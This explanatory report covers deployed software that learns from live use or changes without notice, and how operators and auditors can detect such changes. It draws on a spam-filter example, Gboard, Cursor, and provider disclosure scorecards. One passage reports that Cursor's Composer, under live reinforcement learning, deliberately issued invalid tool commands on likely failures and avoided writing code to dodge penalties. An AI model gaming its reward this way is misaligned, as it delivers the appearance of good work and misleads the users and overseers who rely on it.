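# Hidden machine learning in deployed software: finding, forbidding and logging silent model changes

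## What it means for deployed software to learn in the background

Background learning occurs when a deployed program's learned part changes in response to data it processes in use, without a separate decision by the organisation using it. Examples include a mail filter that adjusts itself whenever somebody reports spam and a phone keyboard that learns its owner's slang. The operator is the organisation that uses such a system and answers for its results, and the provider is the company that makes or hosts it.

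A silent update differs from background learning, though the two overlap. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines it as a change in a system or its behaviour that no disclosure ties to a named version and an effective date. An engineer who edits a setting on a remote service and tells nobody has made a silent update, even though no learning took place. If a provider trains a model on its customers' data and then announces the result with a version name and effective date, the model has learned but the update is not silent.

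### Training, inference and frozen models

A machine-learning model is a calculation that takes an input, such as the text of an email, combines it with stored numbers called weights, and produces an output, such as the probability that the email is spam. A computer finds the weights by training, which means running the model on examples, measuring how wrong the outputs are, and moving each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this, often millions of times. A keyboard model may have around ten million weights, and a large language model may have anywhere from a billion to a trillion.

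Inference is the use of a finished model on new input. Ordinary inference reads the model's weights without changing them. A chatbot can respond to what its user typed ten minutes ago only because the earlier text is part of the input. That text stops having an effect when the conversation ends, unless the system stores something from it.

A frozen model is one whose weights and other learned state stay the same between approved releases. Its answers can still vary, because most language models choose each word partly at random. Its performance can also get worse as conditions change, which specialists call drift. For example, a frozen spam filter misses more spam as spammers find new wording. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, observes that model risk management, the discipline under which firms validate models before relying on them, monitors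 for drift on the assumption that the model stays the same while the world changes. A model that trains in use breaks this assumption, because it is no longer the model that the validators examined.

Nagaraj writes the rule for such a model like this:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η(t) · ∇L(W(t), B(t)) + ξ(t)

W(t) is the full set of weights at step t, and B(t) is the batch of data that has just arrived. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on that batch. The gradient ∇L measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights toward lower loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and ξ is random noise. Providers use much the same rule when they first build a model, but in a self-adapting model B(t) comes from live use.

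### One click on a spam filter

A simple spam filter might have two learned numbers: a bias of −1.0, which applies to every message, and a weight of 0.8, which applies to messages containing the word "invoice". The filter adds up the numbers that apply to a message and converts the sum z to a probability of spam with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). It blocks the message if that probability is 0.5 or more.

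A message containing "invoice" arrives. The sum is −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2, which gives a score of 0.45, and the filter delivers the message. The recipient marks it as spam, so the right answer was 1. For a filter of this type, with the usual loss function, the gradient for both the bias and the weight is the score minus the right answer, or 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. With a learning rate of 0.5, both rise by about 0.275. The bias is now −0.725 and the weight 1.075, which gives a sum of 0.35 and a score of 0.59, so the filter will block the same message if it arrives again.

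The software's program files, version number and installation date are unchanged, but two numbers in a data file are different.

The click also affected mail that has nothing to do with invoices, because the bias is part of every score. A message without the word went from 0.27 to 0.33. Seven such reports in a row, with no corrections the other way, raise the bias above zero, and this filter then blocks everything.

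### Four routes by which behaviour changes

Deployed software can change its behavior in four ways, any of which can be silent. Three of them are learning, because data from use drives the change. In the fourth, a person changes a setting.

The spam filter's weights change where it runs, based on local data. The updated weights are stored on the device or the operator's own server, in a model file or a database beside the program. Someone with access to that machine can see that the file has changed if they know which file to watch, but the provider may see nothing. Two offices that installed the same filter on the same day may have different filters a month later, and the provider may not have a copy of either.

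In other systems, the provider collects data, or something computed from the data, from many users, retrains a central model and sends the result out. Installed software receives a new model file, which the operator can in principle detect. A remote service runs the new weights on the provider's machines, so the operator can look for a change only in the answers. The change also affects users who did nothing to cause it. Suppose a thousand phones run the spam filter, and the provider averages their changes equally. If one user reports the invoice message, the average rise is 0.000275 and the message still gets through on every phone. If four hundred do, the average rise is 0.11 and the filter blocks the message for all thousand users, including the six hundred who reported nothing.

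Learned state can also build up outside the weights. An assistant with a memory writes notes about its user and adds them to the input of later conversations. A retrieval system searches an index of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. When the index grows, the answers can change, but an auditor who compared only the weights would find no difference. Some programs also adjust a threshold based on the traffic they receive. All of this state may be stored on the user's device, on the operator's server or by the provider. Users can sometimes read the list of an assistant's memories, but there is usually no screen that shows them a threshold.

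The remaining way is to change settings by hand. A system prompt is a standing instruction the provider places before the user's input. Safety classifiers are smaller models that screen requests or answers, and routing rules send each request to one of several models. Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model may use before it answers. On a hosted service, these settings are on the provider's servers, where staff can edit them in minutes. Outsiders see very little of this. Abraham and Bucknall note that they cannot inspect production system prompts, and that none of the nine model providers they studied discloses in its responses which route a request took.

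The same authors sort changes by where they happen. Their model layer covers weights, their system layer covers components such as prompts, classifiers, retrieval and routing, and their surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the programming interface to the same model. These layers help someone locate a change, but they don't distinguish learning from editing. Quantization, for instance, alters every weight by storing it with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run, but the model doesn't learn anything in the process.

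Learning and editing can look the same from outside. The spam filter's threshold might fall from 0.50 to 0.44 because the program tracks how often users complain, which is learning, or because an engineer typed 0.44 into a configuration file, which is not. Either way, the filter now blocks a message that scores 0.45, and the recipient cannot tell why the threshold changed.

### A phone keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, has the longest public record of a provider retraining a model on live use. When Google began testing federated learning in Gboard, McMahan and Ramage (2017) explained the method to the public in *Federated Learning*. They defined it as a way for many phones to train one shared model while the training data stays on each phone.

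Whenever Gboard suggested a search query, the phone stored the context and whether the user tapped the suggestion. Later, when the phone was idle, plugged in and on free Wi-Fi, it downloaded the current model, trained it on that stored history and sent Google a compressed summary of how the weights had changed. Google's servers averaged the summaries into a new shared model, and the process repeated. The phone could also use its own improved copy immediately, so one feature could combine local and shared learning.

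Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* lists separate switches for personalising the keyboard and for improving it for everyone, along with a command that deletes the words and data Gboard has stored on the phone. Federated learning is on by default. The keyboard's vocabulary, which is learned state outside the model's weights, can also change. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes techniques for discovering, on users' own devices, words that the keyboard does not yet know.

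*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that more than 30 of Gboard's language models had come from federated training by early 2024. A typical training round used at least 6,500 phones. The Brazilian Portuguese model used more than 12,000 phones a round and took 2,000 rounds over 14 days, and no phone took part more than twice. Google had also made differential privacy a condition for launching such models. This technique limits each person's influence on the model and adds noise during training, so the finished model reveals very little about any one person.

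The 2017 definition no longer covers everything Google calls federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, already in production, in which phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form. Training happens on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that hide their contents from the people who run the machine and can prove which program is running. The paper's definition of federated learning therefore no longer requires data to stay on the device. It requires that participants keep control over their data, over which programs may process it and over how those programs anonymise the results. Google still tells users on its help page that federated learning does not send the text they type to Google. That describes the old system well, but it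 fits the new one only if uploading text that Google cannot decrypt does not count as sending it.

The new system is faster and reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the old system ran for 38 days and used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new one gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them. An English model took three weeks, compared with two months for its predecessor. In a live trial with 3.5 million devices in each arm, it matched the predecessor on typing speed and on how often users corrected its suggestions.

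Outsiders can also see more than before. A public log lists every program that may process the uploads, and a phone checks the log before it sends anything. An auditor can therefore determine how Google may use the data, but not which model a particular phone is running today.

### A coding assistant

Keyboard models take weeks to train, while the code editor Cursor has retrained its models within hours. SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor published its accounts of live training before the sale, so the retraining schedule may have changed since.

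Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports more than 400 million requests a day, each a chance to learn which suggestions users accept and which they ignore. Cursor used those responses to train the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more.

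In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training on that reward therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model that became the default in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

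Each training step changes the model's weights, and the next step needs data from the updated model. So Cursor had to release every new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, to users before it could continue training. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain contrasts this with the usual industry practice of a named release every few months.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a larger model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint to make sure that nothing has become much worse, and deploys it if the results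 are good. The cycle takes about five hours, and Cursor said it could release an improved Composer that often under "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

"As often as every five hours" means at most four or five checkpoints a day, though the number that went live may have been lower. A developer who used Composer at nine in the morning and again at four in the afternoon may still have used two different sets of weights under the same name. Cursor was open about the method, but unless it also gave each checkpoint a name and a date, each one that changed behaviour was a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition.

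Vendors can also use the same kind of data to train a model that they release under a new name. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on material that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it recording how developers work with the software. Because the model had a new name, an operator could see that there was something to re-test.

Customers have some control over how Cursor uses their data. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on a customer's data when Privacy Mode is on, but may use prompts, code and editor actions for training when it is off. If a customer chooses to have its code indexed, Cursor may also store embeddings (lists of numbers that capture what each piece of code is about) on Cursor's servers. That index is learned state outside the weights, and it can exist whether Privacy Mode is on or off.

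Privacy Mode controls whether one customer's data is used for training, and Gboard's switch for improving the keyboard for everyone does the same for one phone. Neither setting prevents the model from changing, though operators can easily assume it does. A firm can withhold all of its own data and still receive a model that other people's data has changed.

### Why providers train on live use

Developers train models on real sessions mainly because users are hard to imitate. Coding models are usually trained in simulated programming environments, and Jackson and colleagues argue that the person giving instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer. With real sessions, developers don't have to simulate the user. In a comparison on live traffic, the retrained Composer 1.5 produced edits that stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.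 These gains are modest, but a provider that can retrain several times a day may not need large gains each time.

Google's experience with typing is similar. People do not text the way they write web pages, and *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that adapting small models to what users actually write improved key measures of mobile typing by 3% to 13%. Starting from artificial conversations written by a large language model, rather than ordinary web text, improved next-word accuracy by 22.8%, but training on real users' data still mattered for launch. Learning from users also saves money, because people accept and reject suggestions as they work and the provider does not have to pay anyone to label examples. McMahan and Ramage gave privacy, faster responses and lower power consumption as reasons Google first moved the training onto phones.

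Live feedback can also train in behaviour that nobody wanted. Cursor at first threw away examples in which its model Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Those commands carried no penalty, so training pushed Composer towards issuing them on purpose when a task was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. It drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor detected the fall in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward. A customer in that period may have noticed only that the assistant asked more questions and wrote less code.

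## Why a system that changes without notice is hard to audit

An audit tests a system as it is when the auditor runs the tests. If an auditor finds in March that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, that finding supports a claim about the tool in September only if the tool has not changed, or has changed only in ways that could not affect the result. The March tests cannot show this, so the auditor needs a record of the changes since then. When the model is bought from a provider, the provider usually holds that record.

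Nagaraj calls the period between the last formal validation and the model's current state the Continuous Validation Gap. The gap matters less for a frozen model, because it is still the model the validators saw. Cursor's Composer could receive a new checkpoint every five hours, so a two-week audit could end more than sixty checkpoints after it began.

### The same audit a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long one audit's findings stayed true. In September 2025, four language models were asked to act as a venture fund. Each read a start-up pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender, origin and university varied, so any consistent difference in the amounts had to come from those details. Each model answered 5,400 times.

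When Facchini returned to the audit a year later, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service used for the audit. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name. That name is a snapshot identifier, which should refer to one fixed version.

The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, but the results had changed. Facchini measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the spread of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. The advantage of founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over founders from less famous universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37. The 0.30 advantage of French names over white American names disappeared. A joint test of all nine measured effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so a shift this large would be rare if nothing had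 changed. In another run five weeks later, the university advantage was 0.38, close to the previous month's 0.37.

The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one effect. The study used only 36 founder names, and no single change remains significant once the analysis accounts for that small number and for testing nine effects at once. The 2025 responses also don't include a record of which model produced them. Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed its servers, its settings or the model itself, and claims only that requests to the same model name got different responses.

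Founders from elite universities still had an advantage in all sixteen runs, across five providers, so the 2025 audit was still useful for deciding where to look, but it was a poor guide to the size and form of the advantage. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the ones it funded 30,435 euros more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, but the gap in amounts shrank to 9,403 euros. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

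New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. In aviation, by contrast, an approval under DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools, lapses when conditions change unless the applicant shows that it still holds, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The paper adds that documents governing AI systems implicitly stay valid forever. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that each certificate name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it rests on, and state what change would require a new evaluation, but concedes that there is no agreement on how large that change must be. Even a certificate that lapses when the model changes is of little use if its holder never learns of the change.

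### Failures that nobody can repeat

An investigator who receives a complaint about a system will usually try to reproduce the failure, which requires the same input, settings and model. Some services let users remove most of the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero or by fixing the seed from which the program draws its random numbers. These controls work only within one snapshot of the model, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, and do not keep that snapshot in service.

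OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model, describes how in the spring of 2025 the company deployed a new version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI withdrew that version and edited the system prompt of the one that remained. This was better for users, but anyone who had saved a worrying answer could no longer test the version that wrote it. The card also notes that its comparison scores for older live models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch, so a provider's own baseline can change too.

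Retiring a model has the same effect, though providers announce it. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026 and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027. Once a model is shut down, nobody outside the company can rerun a test on it to check an old result, except perhaps customers who buy dedicated capacity.

When software learns immediately from a complaint, the complaint can destroy the evidence of the error. The spam filter described earlier delivered an invoice message, and the recipient's report then raised the message's score enough to block it. An investigator who sends the same message through the filter will see it blocked and may conclude that the recipient was mistaken. The version of the filter that made the error is lost unless somebody copied the data file before the recipient reported the message.

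### Copies that drift apart

Copies that learn from different users can quickly start to behave differently. Suppose a law firm and a builder install the spam filter on the same day, and both receive the invoice message. Somebody at the law firm reports it as spam, and its score rises from 0.45 to 0.59, as before. The builder, who was expecting the invoice, confirms it as genuine. The right answer is then 0, so the gradient is 0.45, the bias and the weight each fall by 0.225, and the score drops to 0.34. After one click in each office, the filter blocks the message at the law firm and delivers it at the builder's, although both copies have the same version number.

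An auditor who tests the builder's copy of the filter learns only about that copy. Testing a fresh installation is no better, because the results apply only until the first correction changes the filter. Labelling test messages inside the live filter trains it, so the audit can alter what it is meant to measure.

The same model can differ between hosts even when no learning takes place. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to GPT-5 models by default and OpenAI's own service does not. Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compact number format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the format it uses for the same weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) found in *Model Equality Testing* that 11 of 31 hosted Llama services differed from the weights Meta had released. An audit done through one host therefore needs checking before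 anyone relies on it at another.

### Outputs that return as training data

A system that retrains on data from its own use can also corrupt the records people use to judge it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, defines a model feedback loop as one in which training or validation data depends on decisions made from the model's earlier predictions. Validation data matters most to an auditor because it is used to check whether the model works.

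Suppose the spam filter blocks 100 messages a week and 40 of them are genuine. Few people check their spam folder, so users rescue only two. The operator's log shows two wrongly blocked messages instead of 40. If the filter treats every uncorrected decision as correct, it will also learn from the other 38 that genuine mail of that kind is spam.

The review describes a related loop in which the model's decisions change who appears in the data. If a venture fund retrained a model on its own investments, the model would learn only from founders whom an earlier model had selected. A group that received little money at first would supply few examples later, and in extreme cases could disappear from the training data. These effects may take time to show, so a test before release can miss them.

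OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that decided which model should answer each ChatGPT request. The company trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Users can react only to the model they were given, so the router's choices affect the data it later learns from, creating a feedback loop. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of models that influence what they predict, cites a result by Taori and Hashimoto that such loops stay stable if the model is consistently calibrated, which roughly means that its outputs keep the proportions of the data it learned from. But an auditor would have to test for that condition repeatedly, because one audit covers the loop at only one moment.

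### Names that outlast their models

Hosted services make many of their model changes publicly but keep the same model name. Such a name is called an alias, and the provider can point it at different versions over time. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records the history of the alias deepseek-chat. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the company moved it through ten releases, from V2-0517 to V3.2. Two of the moves came a week apart, on 22 and 29 September 2025. The move in March 2025 raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. In April 2026, deepseek-chat pointed at a mode of V4-Flash, and DeepSeek announced that it would retire the name on 24 July.

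The models behind the newer names that operators adopted also changed. DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July, then retired that generation in September and redirected its requests to V4.1 Flash. The new name for V4.1 Flash, deepseek-flash, was pointed to another version on 17 October.

DeepSeek published a version and a date for each of these updates, so none of them was silent. An operator who reads the log knows when to test again. But because the model's name stays the same, an operator who doesn't read the log can keep calling it, with no change to its own software, and rely on an audit of a model that was replaced months ago.

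A provider can substitute a different model even when the requested name includes a version number. Facchini found that since 8 October 2026 Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash, a switch it disclosed in a changelog. Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model name, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Facchini reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation infrastructure changes a few times a year that can affect the output of an unchanged model. Providers rarely give dates for changes of this sort.

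### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, examines whether an outsider can connect a published safety evaluation to the model that answers a request today. They call that connection the chain of custody, the legal term for the record of who has held a piece of evidence. The scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts that serve other companies' models.

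The scorecard has 29 questions for the nine providers and four more for hosts. The provider questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. One rater answered the questions from public documents and ordinary access to the services, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. Where documents had changed, the rater consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier. Whenever every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score.

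The nine providers averaged 44.4% of the available points, with Meta lowest at 21.6% and Cohere highest at 62.9%. The average weights a machine-readable changelog the same as an evaluation that names the exact model tested, so the individual answers are more useful.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
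| A documented name that fixes one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot users can call | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match a response to the evaluation of the served version | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The providers publish safety work, some of it extensive, but outsiders have no way to connect it to the running service. Anthropic came closest, with a system card whose evaluations refer to the final released snapshot, though some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal versions. Even with Anthropic, the provider supplies the model name in a response, and no public mechanism lets a customer confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name are the ones that were evaluated.

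Changelogs supply little of the missing information. Eight of the nine providers keep one, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe how behaviour changed in each version, and two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot disclose which dated snapshot the chatbot is using. Among hosts, only Together AI discloses numerical precision, and only Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content.

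GPT-5 is hard to audit even though it is well documented. OpenAI's forty-page system card reports safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers call gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which results apply to that name. The dated snapshot is probably gpt-5-thinking, because the card carries the same date and says that developers get direct access to the thinking model. An auditor who records this is still reporting an inference. ChatGPT users have even less information, because the router chose the model and continued to learn after the card was published.

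The scorecard has limits. The co-author reviewed the evidence but did not score the providers independently, so there is no measure of how far two raters would agree. Meta's service was behind a waiting list for part of the study, which left some questions open. The scores cover one period and only what the public can see. A provider may keep excellent internal records, or show them to a large customer who asks. A low score is evidence of poor disclosure, but it does not show that a provider changed anything in secret.

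### What contracts allow

If providers do not supply the missing link, outsiders might try to test for it themselves. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting such tests. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking outright, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain competitive uses, in wording that a lawyer could stretch to cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns.

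The risk to an ordinary operator is probably smaller than the count suggests. A hospital testing its own transcription tool is not a direct competitor of Anthropic, as OpenAI is. Facchini made 248,400 calls to models from five providers under their published terms, and four of those providers are among the six. Still, an independent auditor who plans to publish has reason to get written permission first.

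Facchini read the terms of the five providers and Together AI and found no clause that guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. Providers put notice periods in their documentation, which they can edit. OpenAI promises there to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 without stating a reason. Mistral also gave three months' notice when its policy stated six.

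### The case for letting models change

Providers have good reasons to update models, and an auditor who asked them to stop would often make matters worse. Users had reported that DeepSeek's model mixed Chinese and English or produced stray characters, and the release of 22 September 2025 reduced the problem. OpenAI also used an update to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which an earlier update had introduced.

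A frozen model also becomes steadily less useful. A frozen spam filter, for example, misses more spam as spammers change their wording, even though its audit still describes it accurately.

These benefits come from the change itself, so a provider can still have them if it publishes a version name and a date. Disclosure does have drawbacks. Abraham and Bucknall propose that measured shifts in behaviour and changes to components should trigger it, and they expect providers to object to the compliance work, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. A provider may also want to hide the details of a new safety filter from people trying to defeat it. It can still announce the date the filter changed, and an operator needs only that date to know when to repeat its tests.

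The number of versions is a harder problem, because an operator cannot re-run a full audit for every checkpoint of a model that changes several times a day, even if each checkpoint has a name. Every useful update changes the model, so detecting a difference does little to show whether the update was acceptable. To narrow the work, *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that the provider declare, before training, which decisions the update should affect. Both versions then process the same traffic, and the share of decisions that change outside the declared area is the update's leakage. Leakage includes improvements, because it measures only where the update acted, and other tests are needed to assess the update's quality.

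Suppose an update to the spam filter should affect only messages containing "invoice". After one report, the score of a message without the word rises from 0.27 to 0.33, but the filter still delivers it, so the leakage is zero. After seven reports, the filter blocks everything, and every ordinary message that it used to deliver counts as leakage. The operator could catch that without repeating the whole audit. But calculating leakage requires a declared scope, so nobody can do it for an update that the provider never announced.

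## Finding out whether a piece of software learns

Installed software that learns has to save what it has learned or lose it at the next restart. An inspector can search the operator's machine for this saved data and monitor what passes between that machine and the provider. The steps below start with the easiest, which is to ask whether the software learns.

### Questions for the provider

The operator should ask the provider to answer five questions in writing about every component that filters, ranks, suggests or predicts. The operator can then test those answers in the later steps.

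| Question | An answer the operator can test | An answer that settles little |
|---|---|---|
| What does it learn? | "A weight for each word, and one threshold" | "It uses AI to improve your experience" |
| From whose data? | "This user's corrections only" | "Anonymised data" |
| Where does it keep the result? | A file path, a database table or a named server | "In a secure location" |
| How often does it change? | "After each correction" | "Regularly" |
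| How does the operator switch it off? | A named setting, and what happens to state already learned | "Contact support" |

The last question needs a follow-up, because an off switch may stop the software from learning from this operator's data without erasing what it has already learned. The software may also still use models trained on other people's data, as can happen with Cursor's Privacy Mode.

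A provider's written statement that its software learns is close to conclusive, but a written denial is weaker evidence. The person answering may be thinking only of neural networks or may not know what is inside a component the provider bought from another company. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) found many near-identical models in phone apps. The models came from outside suppliers' software kits and changed with each version of the kit. The operator should therefore ask the provider to answer for licensed components too.

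Product names and marketing cause false alarms. In *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack*, Marian (2026) counted about 70 entries in the list of prediction tasks in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser. Some involve no machine learning. For example, the entry that identifies news feed users only checks whether someone has engaged with the feed at least twice. That rule has no weights, but its result depends on the user's earlier actions, so an operator concerned about changes in the software's behaviour still has reason to list it.

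### Searching for models and training code

The search should cover the program's own folder, each user's profile folder, shared system folders and any database the program creates. Android apps usually store models in their assets folder or raw resources, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025). Some file extensions indicate a model, such as .onnx, .tflite, .safetensors and .gguf, or .mlmodelc on Apple devices. A .bin or .db file could hold a model or any other kind of data.

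Searching for large files will find a language model but miss most other models. In the 2022 scan, the median model inside an app took up 396 KB, and about 90% were smaller than 3 MB. The spam filter described earlier needs only a few bytes for its two numbers.

Researchers have searched apps for machine learning on a large scale for years, and the results depend heavily on which apps they searched. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) examined 16,500 Android apps with a tool that recognised the common deep-learning libraries. The 2022 scan took the most popular apps from several markets, about 15,000 after removing duplicates, and found models in 3,064 of them, about a fifth. A much broader search, which *LLMAID* (2025) reviews, identified 56,682 AI apps among 7,259,232 in a research archive, or 0.8%. Popular apps may use more machine learning, but the last two searches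 also used different counting rules, so neither figure gives the probability that a particular office program uses it.

*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), the newest count, examined an operating system and found 320 model files on one test device running iOS 26.1. The researchers assigned most of them to 53 named families but could not attribute 54 files. An image of the much older iOS 12.5.8 contained five models. One of those, a ranker for Spotlight search, is still in iOS 26 under the same name but has been retrained, so an inventory that lists only file names would not show the change.

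Some models are hard to recognise because the developer has encrypted them. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models, and that researchers could extract 66% of the protected ones. The researchers therefore could not extract the models in about a fifth of such apps (0.59 × 0.34). An operator using an ordinary file search would probably miss more.

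Finding a model shows that the software can make predictions, but not that it learns, so the inspector also looks for training code. General libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can both run and train models, so many products include training code that they never call. The inspector has better evidence if the product calls code whose only purpose is to update a model, such as partial_fit in the Python library scikit-learn or MLUpdateTask in Apple's Core ML.

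A .tflite file, by contrast, is weak evidence of local training. *THEMIS* (2025) explains that developers build a model in TensorFlow and convert it to this compact format for phones, and that nobody can convert it back. Software that trains such a model on a phone would normally save the new weights in a separate file, which the inspector should look for.

The absence of a training library is only weak evidence that a program doesn't learn. The spam filter's whole update rule is one multiplication and one subtraction per weight, which a programmer can write without any library.

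### Comparing files before and after use

Comparing the hashes of files shows whether anything changed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. One click on the spam filter, for example, gives its data file a new hash.

Every busy computer changes thousands of files, though, so the inspector needs a second copy of the software for comparison:

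1. Install the software on two identical virtual machines, note every version number, and record a hash of each model file and each file or database that might hold learned state.
2. Use one copy normally for a set period, including corrections, ratings and rejected suggestions. Leave the other running with the same network access, but do not use it.
3. Close the program on both machines, record the hashes again and compare.
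4. On a spare copy of the used machine, put the old version of each suspicious file back and check whether the old answers return.

If a file changed identically on both machines, the provider almost certainly updated it. Files that changed differently on the two machines are usually logs, caches or timestamps. A file that changed only on the used machine may hold something the software learned, or just a list of recently opened documents.

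The last step separates these cases. Suppose the inspector saves the spam filter's data file while the invoice message scores 0.45. A user then reports the message, and the score rises to 0.59. If the score returns to 0.45 when the inspector restores the old file, that file holds what the filter learned. Restoring an old log would leave the score at 0.59. The inspector should run the same messages each time and leave them unlabelled. A fixed set of test inputs, run repeatedly to see whether the answers change, is called a canary set.

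A program may write the time into a database whenever it opens the database, which changes the hash even if nothing else is different. The inspector should therefore export the tables and compare them row by row.

The test can also miss learning, most easily if it is too short. If a program retrains once a week at a fixed hour, a three-day test that starts at a random time has a 3 in 7 chance of including that hour. Other programs train only under certain conditions. Phones running Gboard trained only while plugged in, so an inspector who unplugged the test phone every evening would have seen no learning. A filter that retrains after fifty corrections will seem not to learn if the inspector makes only ten. A negative result therefore applies only to the files compared, the way the inspector used the software and the length of the test.

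The comparison also will not find learned state on the provider's servers. One way to look for it is to sign in to the used account on a fresh machine. If the personal suggestions appear there too, the provider has stored whatever produces them, although this may be only a plain copy of the user's settings.

### Watching the machine while nobody uses it

Training that doesn't run when the user clicks often runs at night. To find it, the inspector lists the scheduled jobs (Task Scheduler on Windows, launch agents on a Mac, cron or systemd timers on Linux), then records processor load, graphics-card load and network traffic for several nights, noting which program is responsible for each.

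If a scheduled job named "retrain" runs at 2 a.m. and a model file then has a new hash, that is good evidence of local learning. The job's name alone is not good evidence, because the job may belong to a feature the operator has never switched on. An empty list of scheduled jobs doesn't rule out learning either, since a running program can start work on its own timer.

Load is a poorer clue, because virus scans, search indexing, backups, video processing and models that are only answering questions can all keep an otherwise idle machine busy. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, from the security vendor TrendAI, warns that any secure website can run the model built into Chrome with no sign to the user. Low load doesn't rule out learning either, because a program can learn by updating just two numbers, which takes almost no time.

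In network traffic, a large download followed by a changed model file suggests that the provider replaced the model. An upload could contain training examples, a federated-learning summary, a crash report or a backup, and encryption usually hides which. The upload's size helps only a little in telling these apart. A summary for a keyboard model with ten million weights would take 40 MB at four bytes per weight and much less after compression, while a week of one person's corrections might fit in a few kilobytes and go unnoticed among ordinary usage statistics.

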